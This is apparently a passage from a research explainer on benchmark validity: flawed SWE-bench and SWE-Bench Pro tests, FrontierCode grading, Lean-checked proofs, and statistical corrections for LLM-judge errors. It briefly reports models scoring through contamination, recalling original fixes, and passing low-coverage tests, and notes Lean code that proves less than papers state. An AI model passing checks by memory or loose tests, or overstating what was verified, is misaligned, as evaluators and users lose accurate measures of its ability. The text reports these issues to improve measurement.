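METR found many false accepts and very few false rejects. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI had looked for false rejects elsewhere, in an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. Partly because of this audit, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same.

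In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details of one specific solution, as in the pylint example. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. One task from the mathematics library sympy comes from a pull request that fixed three issues. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed the tests.

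The 59.4% applies to problems that OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark if the other 362 problems are sound. This is compatible with METR's result, because METR's sample had only 27 issues, so the true share with a false reject could be as high as 19%. A patch that fails an unfair test may also be a bad patch.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over up to 15 turns per problem, and all three could reproduce original fixes or exact wording from some tasks. Contamination makes unfair tests worse by favoring models that remember the solution. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly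 ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1. An equally good programmer who didn't remember this would probably have failed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raises the possibility that OpenAI has a strategic motive for doing so, since contaminated scores can make OpenAI's rivals look better. The flaws in the published examples are plain whatever the motive. The overall percentage is harder for outsiders to check because, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI did not release its verdicts on individual tasks.

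OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026, five months after making the recommendation, OpenAI retracted it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, having estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

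For this audit, an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them by running the code and tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public set. Both counts leave out any broken tasks that the filter did not flag, so they may be too low.

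The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature. These were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Low coverage is probably easier to overlook than excessive strictness, because a bad patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate, as a good patch rejected by a strict test does.

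### Errors that cancel

Overly strict tests cause false rejects, which lower the score, while low-coverage tests cause false accepts, which raise it. If 60 of 100 patches are good and strict tests reject 12 of them, the score is 48. If low-coverage tests instead accept 12 of the 40 bad patches, the score is 72. If the tests have both flaws, the score is 60, which is correct even though 24 of the 100 verdicts are wrong.

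These errors also make a strong model and a weak one look closer than they are. Strict tests reject some correct patches, which lowers the strong model's score more because it writes more correct patches. The weak model gains more from low-coverage tests, which accept some incorrect patches. Contamination can then reverse the ranking if only the weak model has memorized the details that the strict tests require.

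The scores on SWE-Bench Pro suggest that something like this happened there. Frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public set in eight months. If no model could pass a broken task, the maximum would have been 72.6% by the agent review's count and 65.9% by the engineers'. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agent review's count, or 105 by the engineers'. Low coverage was the main flaw in only about 30 or 69 tasks, respectively, so the model also passed some tasks with a different main flaw. It may have guessed the missing requirement or remembered it, or the reviewers may have been too severe, and the score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

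### Grading whether a maintainer would merge

If passing the tests is not enough, a benchmark could try to score what maintainers look for. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, attempts this with FrontierCode. More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and wrote the criteria a patch must meet. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the grader works, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) largely keeps the same method.

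| What the grader checks | How | Does it use an LLM? |
|---|---|---|
| The patch works | Runs hidden tests; on complex tasks, an LLM first adapts the tests or the code so that names and wording match | Sometimes |
| The project still builds and nothing else breaks | Runs the project's own commands | No |
| The model's own tests are meaningful | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail | No |
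| The patch changes only what it needs to | Limits the files and lines it may change; an LLM may check where the changes fall | Sometimes |
| The code is readable and follows local conventions | An LLM compares the changes with written instructions | Yes |

Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

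One FrontierCode task requires a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to handle every warning message in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long message and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text, so the patch would pass a test of the program's behaviour. FrontierCode gives it zero because the code would break if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text. The zero is a false reject if it is meant to measure whether the program works today, but it is presumably correct about whether this maintainer would merge the patch.

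FrontierCode also grades models on unstated requirements, such as fixing the same bug in a neighbouring part of the code. OpenAI counted hidden requirements as a flaw in the SWE-bench tests. The difference is whether a competent programmer could work out the requirement. Someone who reads the surrounding code can find a second copy of a bug, but can't discover that the tests require a function to be named `get_annotation`. In practice, whoever writes the criteria has to judge which requirements a programmer could work out.

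Cognition did more checking than most benchmark developers report. Each task's author tried to pass with a bad solution, to expose false accepts, and wrote a valid but unusual solution, to expose false rejects. The author also had to write four solutions of different quality to see whether their scores differed. Other developers and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task. For version 2.0, the company audited the reference solutions more rigorously, and in 80% of tasks they now differ from the code the project merged.

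The evidence that this worked is less clear. Lu and colleagues say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false-accept rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another make the different claim that it makes 81% fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. They also don't report a study like METR's, in which maintainers who had not written the criteria judged the same patches without knowing the grader's verdict.

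When Cognition released version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%. The current best is 49.1%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These scores are weighted, so 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's patches.

Errors in the grader may account for some of the missing points. If a task had ten blockers and each wrongly failed 2% of good patches, independently of the others, about 18% of good patches would score zero. Adding criteria makes the problem worse. Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers than the previous version, which in this example would raise the share to about 25%. Careful work on each criterion reduces the problem.

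Cognition also trains coding models and scores them on FrontierCode. In *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), it advertised a score of 50.0% on version 1.1. The same model scored 23.9% on version 2.0 and fell from third to sixth among the eight models Cognition compared, so the new version doesn't appear to have been designed to favor it. But Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't examine the criteria as OpenAI examined the tests in SWE-bench.

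### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a fixed check can come much closer to the property of interest. In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that one of its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. Roughly, the conjecture states that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time. The proof covers every dimension and also settles two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and by the next day had a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

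A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a program can check each one mechanically, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. A proof in Lean covers every case in the statement, whereas a test suite tries a program on only some inputs. If the property of interest is whether the code proves the formal statement, almost nothing is left to validate, because a formal proof is by definition a series of steps that follows the rules Lean checks. Bridgman's idea that a concept is the same as the procedure for measuring it nearly works here, though it fails badly for reasoning quality.

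Proof checking in Lean isn't perfect, since Lean is itself a program and has had a bug that affected its soundness. Lee (2026) also notes in *(auto)formalization, but why* that a verified result holds only relative to the axioms and assumptions in the proof. A rejection means much less than an acceptance, because Lean rejects the submitted code if the proof has a gap, even when the theorem is true.

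Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, it asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the result until Anthropic had lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

The larger question is whether the formal statement says what mathematicians meant. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and a careless translation into Lean might read: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$,

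$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and setting $a$, $b$ and $c$ to 0 gives $0 + 0 = 0$. Lean still accepts the statement as properly written.

People would notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If the translator had accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. Proving a statement is therefore good evidence that it isn't too strong, but no evidence that it is strong enough.

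Checking the statement can take a lot of work. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem that was open when the translation began, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. The statement of the classification theorem for finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

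For local smoothing, mathematicians have to confirm that the Lean code defines a wave and its focusing in the usual way, and that the formal statement covers every case in the conjecture. They could also derive known consequences from the statement. If it implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is easier to state, it can't be an empty claim.

OpenAI's other releases show why this reading matters. In early October it published hundreds of papers, many with Lean code. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Buzzard counted 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed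 otherwise, and Buzzard had no particular reason to expect the remaining checks to fail.

The same distinction applies to OpenAI's six papers of 4 December 2026 on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture states that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the standard sphere. Lean accepted a proof that one space is a counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the accepted proof covers only one.

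## How a learned scorer's error rates change the result

Lean almost never accepts a faulty proof, but an LLM judge regularly passes bad answers and fails good ones. The share of answers a judge passes therefore depends on both the system's performance and the judge's mistakes. If we have measured how often the judge errs, we can estimate the system's performance from that share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from a screening test that misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones.

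### From true accuracy to pass rate

Let θ be a system's true accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that the reference labels count as correct. The judge has sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀. Correct answers make up a share θ of the total, and the judge passes a fraction q₁ of them. Incorrect answers make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the judge wrongly passes a fraction 1 − q₀ of those. The expected pass rate is the sum:

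$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. The formula then becomes p = 0.3 + 0.6θ.

| True accuracy | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pass rate | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

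This judge overstates accuracy when the true value is below 0.75 and understates it when the true value is higher, so, like the flawed software tests, it makes strong and weak systems look closer than they are. At 0.75 the errors cancel, because false accepts and false rejects each make up 7.5% of all answers. For any imperfect judge, the errors cancel at a true accuracy of (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁).

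The 0.6 that multiplies θ is Youden's J, or q₁ + q₀ − 1. It determines how much of a real improvement appears in the score. If a system's θ rises from 0.50 to 0.60, its score from this judge rises by six points. With a J of zero, the score would not change.

Solving the formula for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The numerator subtracts the pass rate that a system with no correct answers would get, which is 0.3 here. Dividing by J then undoes the shrinkage. A pass rate of 0.60 becomes 0.30/0.60, or 0.50, which is the true accuracy in the table. The result can also be impossible. A pass rate of 0.25 would give a corrected accuracy of about −0.08, either because of sampling error or because the error rates don't apply to that system.

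### Why more verdicts do not help much

In practice nobody knows q₁ and q₀ exactly. Evaluators estimate them from a calibration set, a group of answers that have both a human label and the judge's verdict. The corrected score is then uncertain for two reasons: the judge has scored a limited number of answers, and people have labelled a limited number of calibration answers. Lee and colleagues include both in their confidence interval. Apart from some small adjustments for small samples, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, where the squared standard error is

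$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge has scored, m₀ is the number of calibration answers that people labelled incorrect, and m₁ is the number they labelled correct.

If the judge scores 1,000 answers from a system with a true accuracy of 0.50, and the calibration set has 100 answers of each kind, the interval is about ±10.3 percentage points. Scoring a million answers instead only narrows the interval to ±8.9 points, because it reduces the first term in the brackets almost to zero but doesn't change the other two.

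Without the correction, a larger test set narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. The usual interval around the raw pass rate of 0.60 is ±3 points with 1,000 answers and ±0.1 points with a million, and neither contains the true value of 0.50. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true accuracy except at a few of these values, whereas the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at all of them.

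They estimate that an interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 calibration labels when this judge passes 30% of the answers. This case is unusually easy because a 30% pass rate corresponds to a corrected accuracy of zero, and the interval can't go below zero. At a true accuracy of 0.50, the formula requires about 640 labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

Choosing the calibration answers well somewhat reduces the number needed. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten correct and ten incorrect answers to get a rough estimate of the judge's errors, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. If a system is right 90% of the time, for example, it helps to label mostly correct answers, because q₁ then matters more than q₀.

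But 640 is more labels than the evaluator would need without a judge, since labelling 384 randomly chosen answers by hand gives the same precision. Lee and colleagues derive when the corrected judge does better than hand labelling alone. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, it never does better unless both are above roughly 0.85. At 0.90, it does better when the true accuracy is between about 0.17 and 0.83.

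They measured seven LLM judges against votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 and other strong judges came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini met it.

### Correcting the average instead of the error rates

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same labels. It doesn't estimate q₁ and q₀ at all. It compares the judge's pass rate with the human one on the calibration set, and subtracts the difference from the judge's pass rate on the other answers:

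$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p - (\hat p_{\text{cal}} - \bar Y_{\text{cal}})$$

Suppose that people pass 96 of 200 calibration answers and the judge passes 116, so the judge's pass rate is 10 percentage points too high. If the judge passes 60% of the remaining answers, PPI subtracts those 10 points and estimates the accuracy at 50%.

An improved version, PPI++, starts from the human pass rate and lets the judge adjust it:

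$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar Y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge and gives 0.48, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. For this judge it is about 0.63, which gives 0.49. If the judge is useless, the best λ goes to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, which is near zero for a useless judge, so it can produce almost any number.

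When judge verdicts are plentiful, the share of human labels that PPI++ saves is the squared correlation between verdicts and labels. For yes-or-no verdicts this is

$$\rho^2 = J^2\,\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{p(1-p)}$$

For the judge in the example, at a true accuracy of 0.50, it is 0.375. The formulas give the following numbers of human labels for a 95% interval of ±5 points, again with unlimited verdicts:

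| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 640 |
| Human labels only | 384 |
| PPI | 292 |
| PPI++ | 240 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. It also proves that for yes-or-no verdicts, no standard estimator can improve on PPI++.

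In their test on real data, they took between 414 and 494 Chatbot Arena votes for each of three pairs of models, used 10% of the votes as calibration labels, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. Across 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is most of the possible range from 0 to 1. In some comparisons, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true win rate.

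The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. By the ordinary formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide on their own, so it isn't clear that the judges contributed anything here.

PPI also has a weakness that Rogan–Gladen doesn't. It needs calibration answers that are a random sample of the kind of answers the evaluator is scoring. Suppose an evaluator reuses an old calibration set with an accuracy of 0.75. At that accuracy the example judge's mistakes cancel, so PPI subtracts nothing. If the new system's true accuracy is 0.50, PPI returns the raw score of 0.60. PPI++ gives about 0.66, because its estimate is also pulled toward the old set's accuracy. Rogan–Gladen still gives 0.50, because a different mix of correct and incorrect answers doesn't change the judge's error rate on each kind. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen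 for this reason, and because calibration sets are expensive enough that people do reuse them.

With very few labels, PPI's intervals may be too narrow. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) finds that its sample-size formulas become noticeably inaccurate below 20 labels. In simulations, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found that when the labelled sample is small, the standard PPI significance test can too often detect differences that don't exist. They offer a permutation test as a safer alternative, though it loses some power to detect real differences.

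### When a ranking survives

People often care less about a system's exact accuracy than about whether it is better than another one. If the judge has the same error rates for systems A and B, subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

$$p_A - p_B = J(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

As long as J is positive, the better system has the higher expected score, so the systems can be ranked without correcting the scores. The gap between their expected scores is smaller than the true gap, however. A negative J would reverse the order.

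The error rates may well differ between systems, for instance because the judge likes the style of one of them. Suppose that A has a true accuracy of 0.70 and B of 0.65, and that the judge is more lenient with B:

| | True accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.6600 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.7225 |

B is worse than A but scores about six points higher. J is positive and fairly large for both systems, so the reversal comes entirely from the difference in the judge's error rates, as it passes 30% of B's wrong answers and only 10% of A's.

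Correcting each system's score with the scorer's error rates on that system's answers recovers 0.70 for A and 0.65 for B. If the evaluator has human labels only for A's answers and uses A's rates for both systems, A's score becomes 0.70, but B's becomes (0.7225 − 0.1)/0.8, or about 0.778. This correction increases B's false lead from 0.0625 to about 0.078. Using B's rates for both systems would increase it to about 0.096.

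This happens with any shared correction when J is between 0 and 1. It subtracts the same amount from both scores and divides both by J, so it always widens the gap and never changes the order. An evaluator therefore can't use it to check whether the raw scores put the wrong system ahead.

### A correction that made the ranking more wrong

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines how much this mistake affects the estimate. The mistake is realistic because the main practical attraction of Rogan–Gladen is that calibration labels can be reused for a new system.

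In Fiedler's simulations, one system is five points more accurate than the other. In one series, the judge's J differs by 0.05 between the systems, and the judge's overall quality varies. Even at moderate J, the intervals from the shared correction contain the true difference less often than they should, and this coverage drops further as J falls. In another series, J stays at 0.3 for the weaker system and rises for the stronger one. Once the difference in J (ΔJ) reaches 0.3, the shared correction is more biased than the raw scores. PPI++ stays close to 95% coverage, but it requires human labels for both systems.

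Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions. The judge saw a model's reasoning without its final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The reference labels came from the answer key. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration, and the shared correction used labels only for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an existing system and Gemma a new one.

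With Mistral Large as the judge, J in mathematics was 0.397 for Gemma and 0.516 for Qwen. In biology it was 0.382 for Qwen but only 0.094 for Gemma, which is not clearly better than chance. The estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, with their 95% intervals, were as follows:

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.003 | +0.048 |
| Raw judge scores | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
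| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own rates | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |

In biology, Gemma was about five points better than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge, Mistral Large, had failed about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and only about 1% of Qwen's, so its error rates on Qwen's answers were badly wrong for Gemma's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had J values of 0.181 and 0.528, and the shared correction gave −0.218.

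Using each model's own rates removed the confident error, but left an interval more than 1 wide on a scale where accuracies run from 0 to 1. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and its interval just missed the true value. The estimate was similar with the other judge. Since PPI++ relies mostly on the human-labelled set when the judge is poor, the calibration questions probably happened to favour Gemma.

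Fiedler also derives the size of the error. When an evaluator corrects a system's score with another system's rates, the bias is approximately

$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J_{\text{borrowed}}}$$

where Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the system's own sensitivity and specificity minus the borrowed ones. For system B in the earlier example, this is (0.65 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.20)/0.80, or 0.128, which is exactly the distance between 0.778 and 0.65. The same differences in error rates do more damage when the borrowed J is small. Switching to PPI++ with shared labels doesn't help, because the only version that would be unbiased turns out to be algebraically identical to Rogan–Gladen.

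### What to check before trusting a correction

Fiedler proposes that evaluators report J for every system and ΔJ for every comparison, with confidence intervals. Evaluators would also state which correction they used, whose answers they calibrated it on, and which sources of randomness the intervals include. When J is low or ΔJ is clearly different from zero, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for an estimator that gives a more favorable result.

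The diagnostics would have given clear warning in biology, where the intervals for ΔJ excluded zero for both judges. They were less useful in mathematics, where both intervals included zero but the shared correction still showed a confident lead for Qwen, even though the two models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats the diagnostics as warning signs and does not take a good result as a guarantee.

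ΔJ can also miss differences in a judge's error rates. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 for one system, and the reverse for another, J is 0.7 for both and ΔJ is zero, but correcting the first system's score with the second system's rates overstates its accuracy by 0.14. Something similar seems to have happened in Fiedler's results for engineering. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval for ΔJ included zero, but specificity was 0.637 for Gemma and 0.796 for Qwen, a difference too large to be chance. The shared correction put Gemma 21 points ahead when the true lead was about one point. Comparing q₁ and q₀ separately would have revealed the problem, and evaluators who have estimated J already have both numbers.

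All of these checks need human labels for each system, which sharing calibration was meant to avoid collecting. Fiedler suggests that once a judge has proved stable for a set of systems, evaluators can share calibration in later evaluations. But a new model may behave differently from every model in the original set.

### How many labels can a judge save?

If each new system needs its own human labels, the judge is worth having only if it substantially reduces the number needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives. A judge is no more accurate in this sense if its verdicts match the reference labels no more often than the system's answers are correct.

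The first part of the proof is that any unbiased method using yes-or-no verdicts can make each label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, a limit that PPI++ achieves. The second part is that if the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time but no more often than the system is right, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the gain is at most a factor of two.

For example, suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge's verdicts match the labels on 90 of them. The judge could achieve that by passing every answer, but its verdicts would then contain no information. At best, it fails all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones, so half of the answers it fails are correct. In that case, the squared correlation between verdicts and labels is 0.44, and 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate as precise as 180 labels alone.

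Dorner and colleagues measured the possible gain on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-Bench, where the judge compares chatbots' answers. The gain stayed below a factor of two, and often well below on MMLU, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but the gain was still below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

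The limit depends on how the judge compares with the system, so better judges don't remove it. A company that has just trained the best model so far has no stronger model to grade it with. But grading can be easier than answering, since someone who couldn't write a program may still be able to see that it crashes. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum gain rises to a factor of four.

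The same paper gives an example in which a judge reverses a ranking. The judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and its answers are used as the answer key. Systems C and D get the same 80 right, plus 5 more for C and 15 more for D, so their true scores are 85 and 95. Those extra correct answers are the only ones that differ from the judge's, so the judge gives C 95 and D 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking is always completely reversed when the questions have only two answers and every system is right wherever the judge is.

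The judge agrees with the reference labels on 80% of the verdicts for both C and D. A high agreement rate is therefore a poor reason to trust a judge's ranking. With 85% agreement, the bias could be as large as 15 points in either direction. Without knowing more about the errors, one could only be sure of the order of systems more than 30 points apart, and leading models usually differ by a few points.

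### Ways around the limit

The theorem covers unbiased methods that choose which answers to label at random. Researchers have since tried relaxing both conditions. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a little bias in exchange for less random error. Their method estimates the system's failure rate together with the judge's error rates, and keeps those error rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This stops a small calibration set from producing absurd values. The mean squared error fell by up to about 9%. It fell by up to about 30% when they also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence, with the largest gains when there were few labels. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 40% more labels, which is useful but doesn't remove the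 need for human labelling.

In another approach, a cheap judge passes low-confidence cases to a more expensive one. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes this as using calibrated confidence to decide when to escalate. Dorner and colleagues warn about a related approach, letting judges abstain when their confidence is low. If a judge abstains more often on one system's answers than on another's, leaving those answers out can introduce a new bias.

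*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) considers how to apply PPI to many evaluations at once. Gao and colleagues adapted PPI for comparing machine translation systems. They show that an automatic metric is useful for this if the differences between its scores for two systems correlate with the differences between the human scores. The squared correlation is the share of human labels the metric saves. Even a metric that tends to score the worse translation higher can save labels, because PPI++ can give it a negative weight.

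Their results also show why human labels are still needed. Intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, should have contained the true difference between two systems 95% of the time, but did so only about 30% of the time. Combining GEMBA's scores with human labels using PPI brought coverage close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than human labels alone.

### What the corrected score refers to

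In all of these methods, θ is the share of answers whose reference label is "correct". Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree about each answer or have a procedure for settling disagreements, and they treat the outcome as the truth. In Fiedler's study the reference was the answer key, so the corrected score estimates how often Gemma picked the right letter. The judge, however, had read Gemma's reasoning. If Gemma reached the correct letter through a bad argument and the judge failed the answer, this was counted as the judge's error, although the judge might have assessed the reasoning correctly.

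The correction therefore doesn't remove errors in the human labels. Suppose half of a system's answers are fit to use, and the human raters accept all of these and a fifth of the rest. The reference accuracy is then 0.60. With enough calibration labels from the same raters, both Rogan–Gladen and PPI will return 0.60 with a narrow interval, and the true accuracy of 0.50 will be well outside it.

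## Judge preferences that more comparisons cannot remove

Rogan–Gladen and PPI both need human labels. Without them, an evaluator can still use the verdicts alone to correct a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first, by fitting a model that includes this preference and then subtracting it. The same method can't correct a preference for length or formatting, however many verdicts the evaluator collects.

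### From wins to quality scores

In pairwise judging, an LLM judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the method and its biases. GPT-4's choices matched people's choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

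The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of answers, so evaluators need a way to combine an incomplete set of wins and losses. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a quality, s, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their qualities:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

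If a judge picks A over B in 69 of 100 comparisons, the estimated gap between their scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(69/31), or 0.8. If B is also 0.8 ahead of C, the model predicts that A will beat C 83% of the time, even if the judge never compared the two. Adding the same number to every score changes none of these predictions, so the scores have no natural zero.

"Quality" here means whatever makes the judge choose an answer.

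### What else judges respond to

Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showing judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0% of cases and Claude v1 in only 23.8%. Claude v1 chose whichever answer came first in 75.0% of cases. The test was hard because some pairs of answers were too similar for even people to tell apart.

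Some much newer judges still have this position bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for fifteen judges. The estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 would each choose the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time, and GPT-5.1 about 72%. DeepSeek-chat would choose the second about 92% of the time. The usual remedy is to ask the judge for a verdict in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice.

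To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of the list that contained no new information. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini marked down answers padded with obvious filler, but when two answers had the same content, it always chose the one with authoritative-sounding elaboration. It also always chose answers with headings and lists over the same content in plain text.

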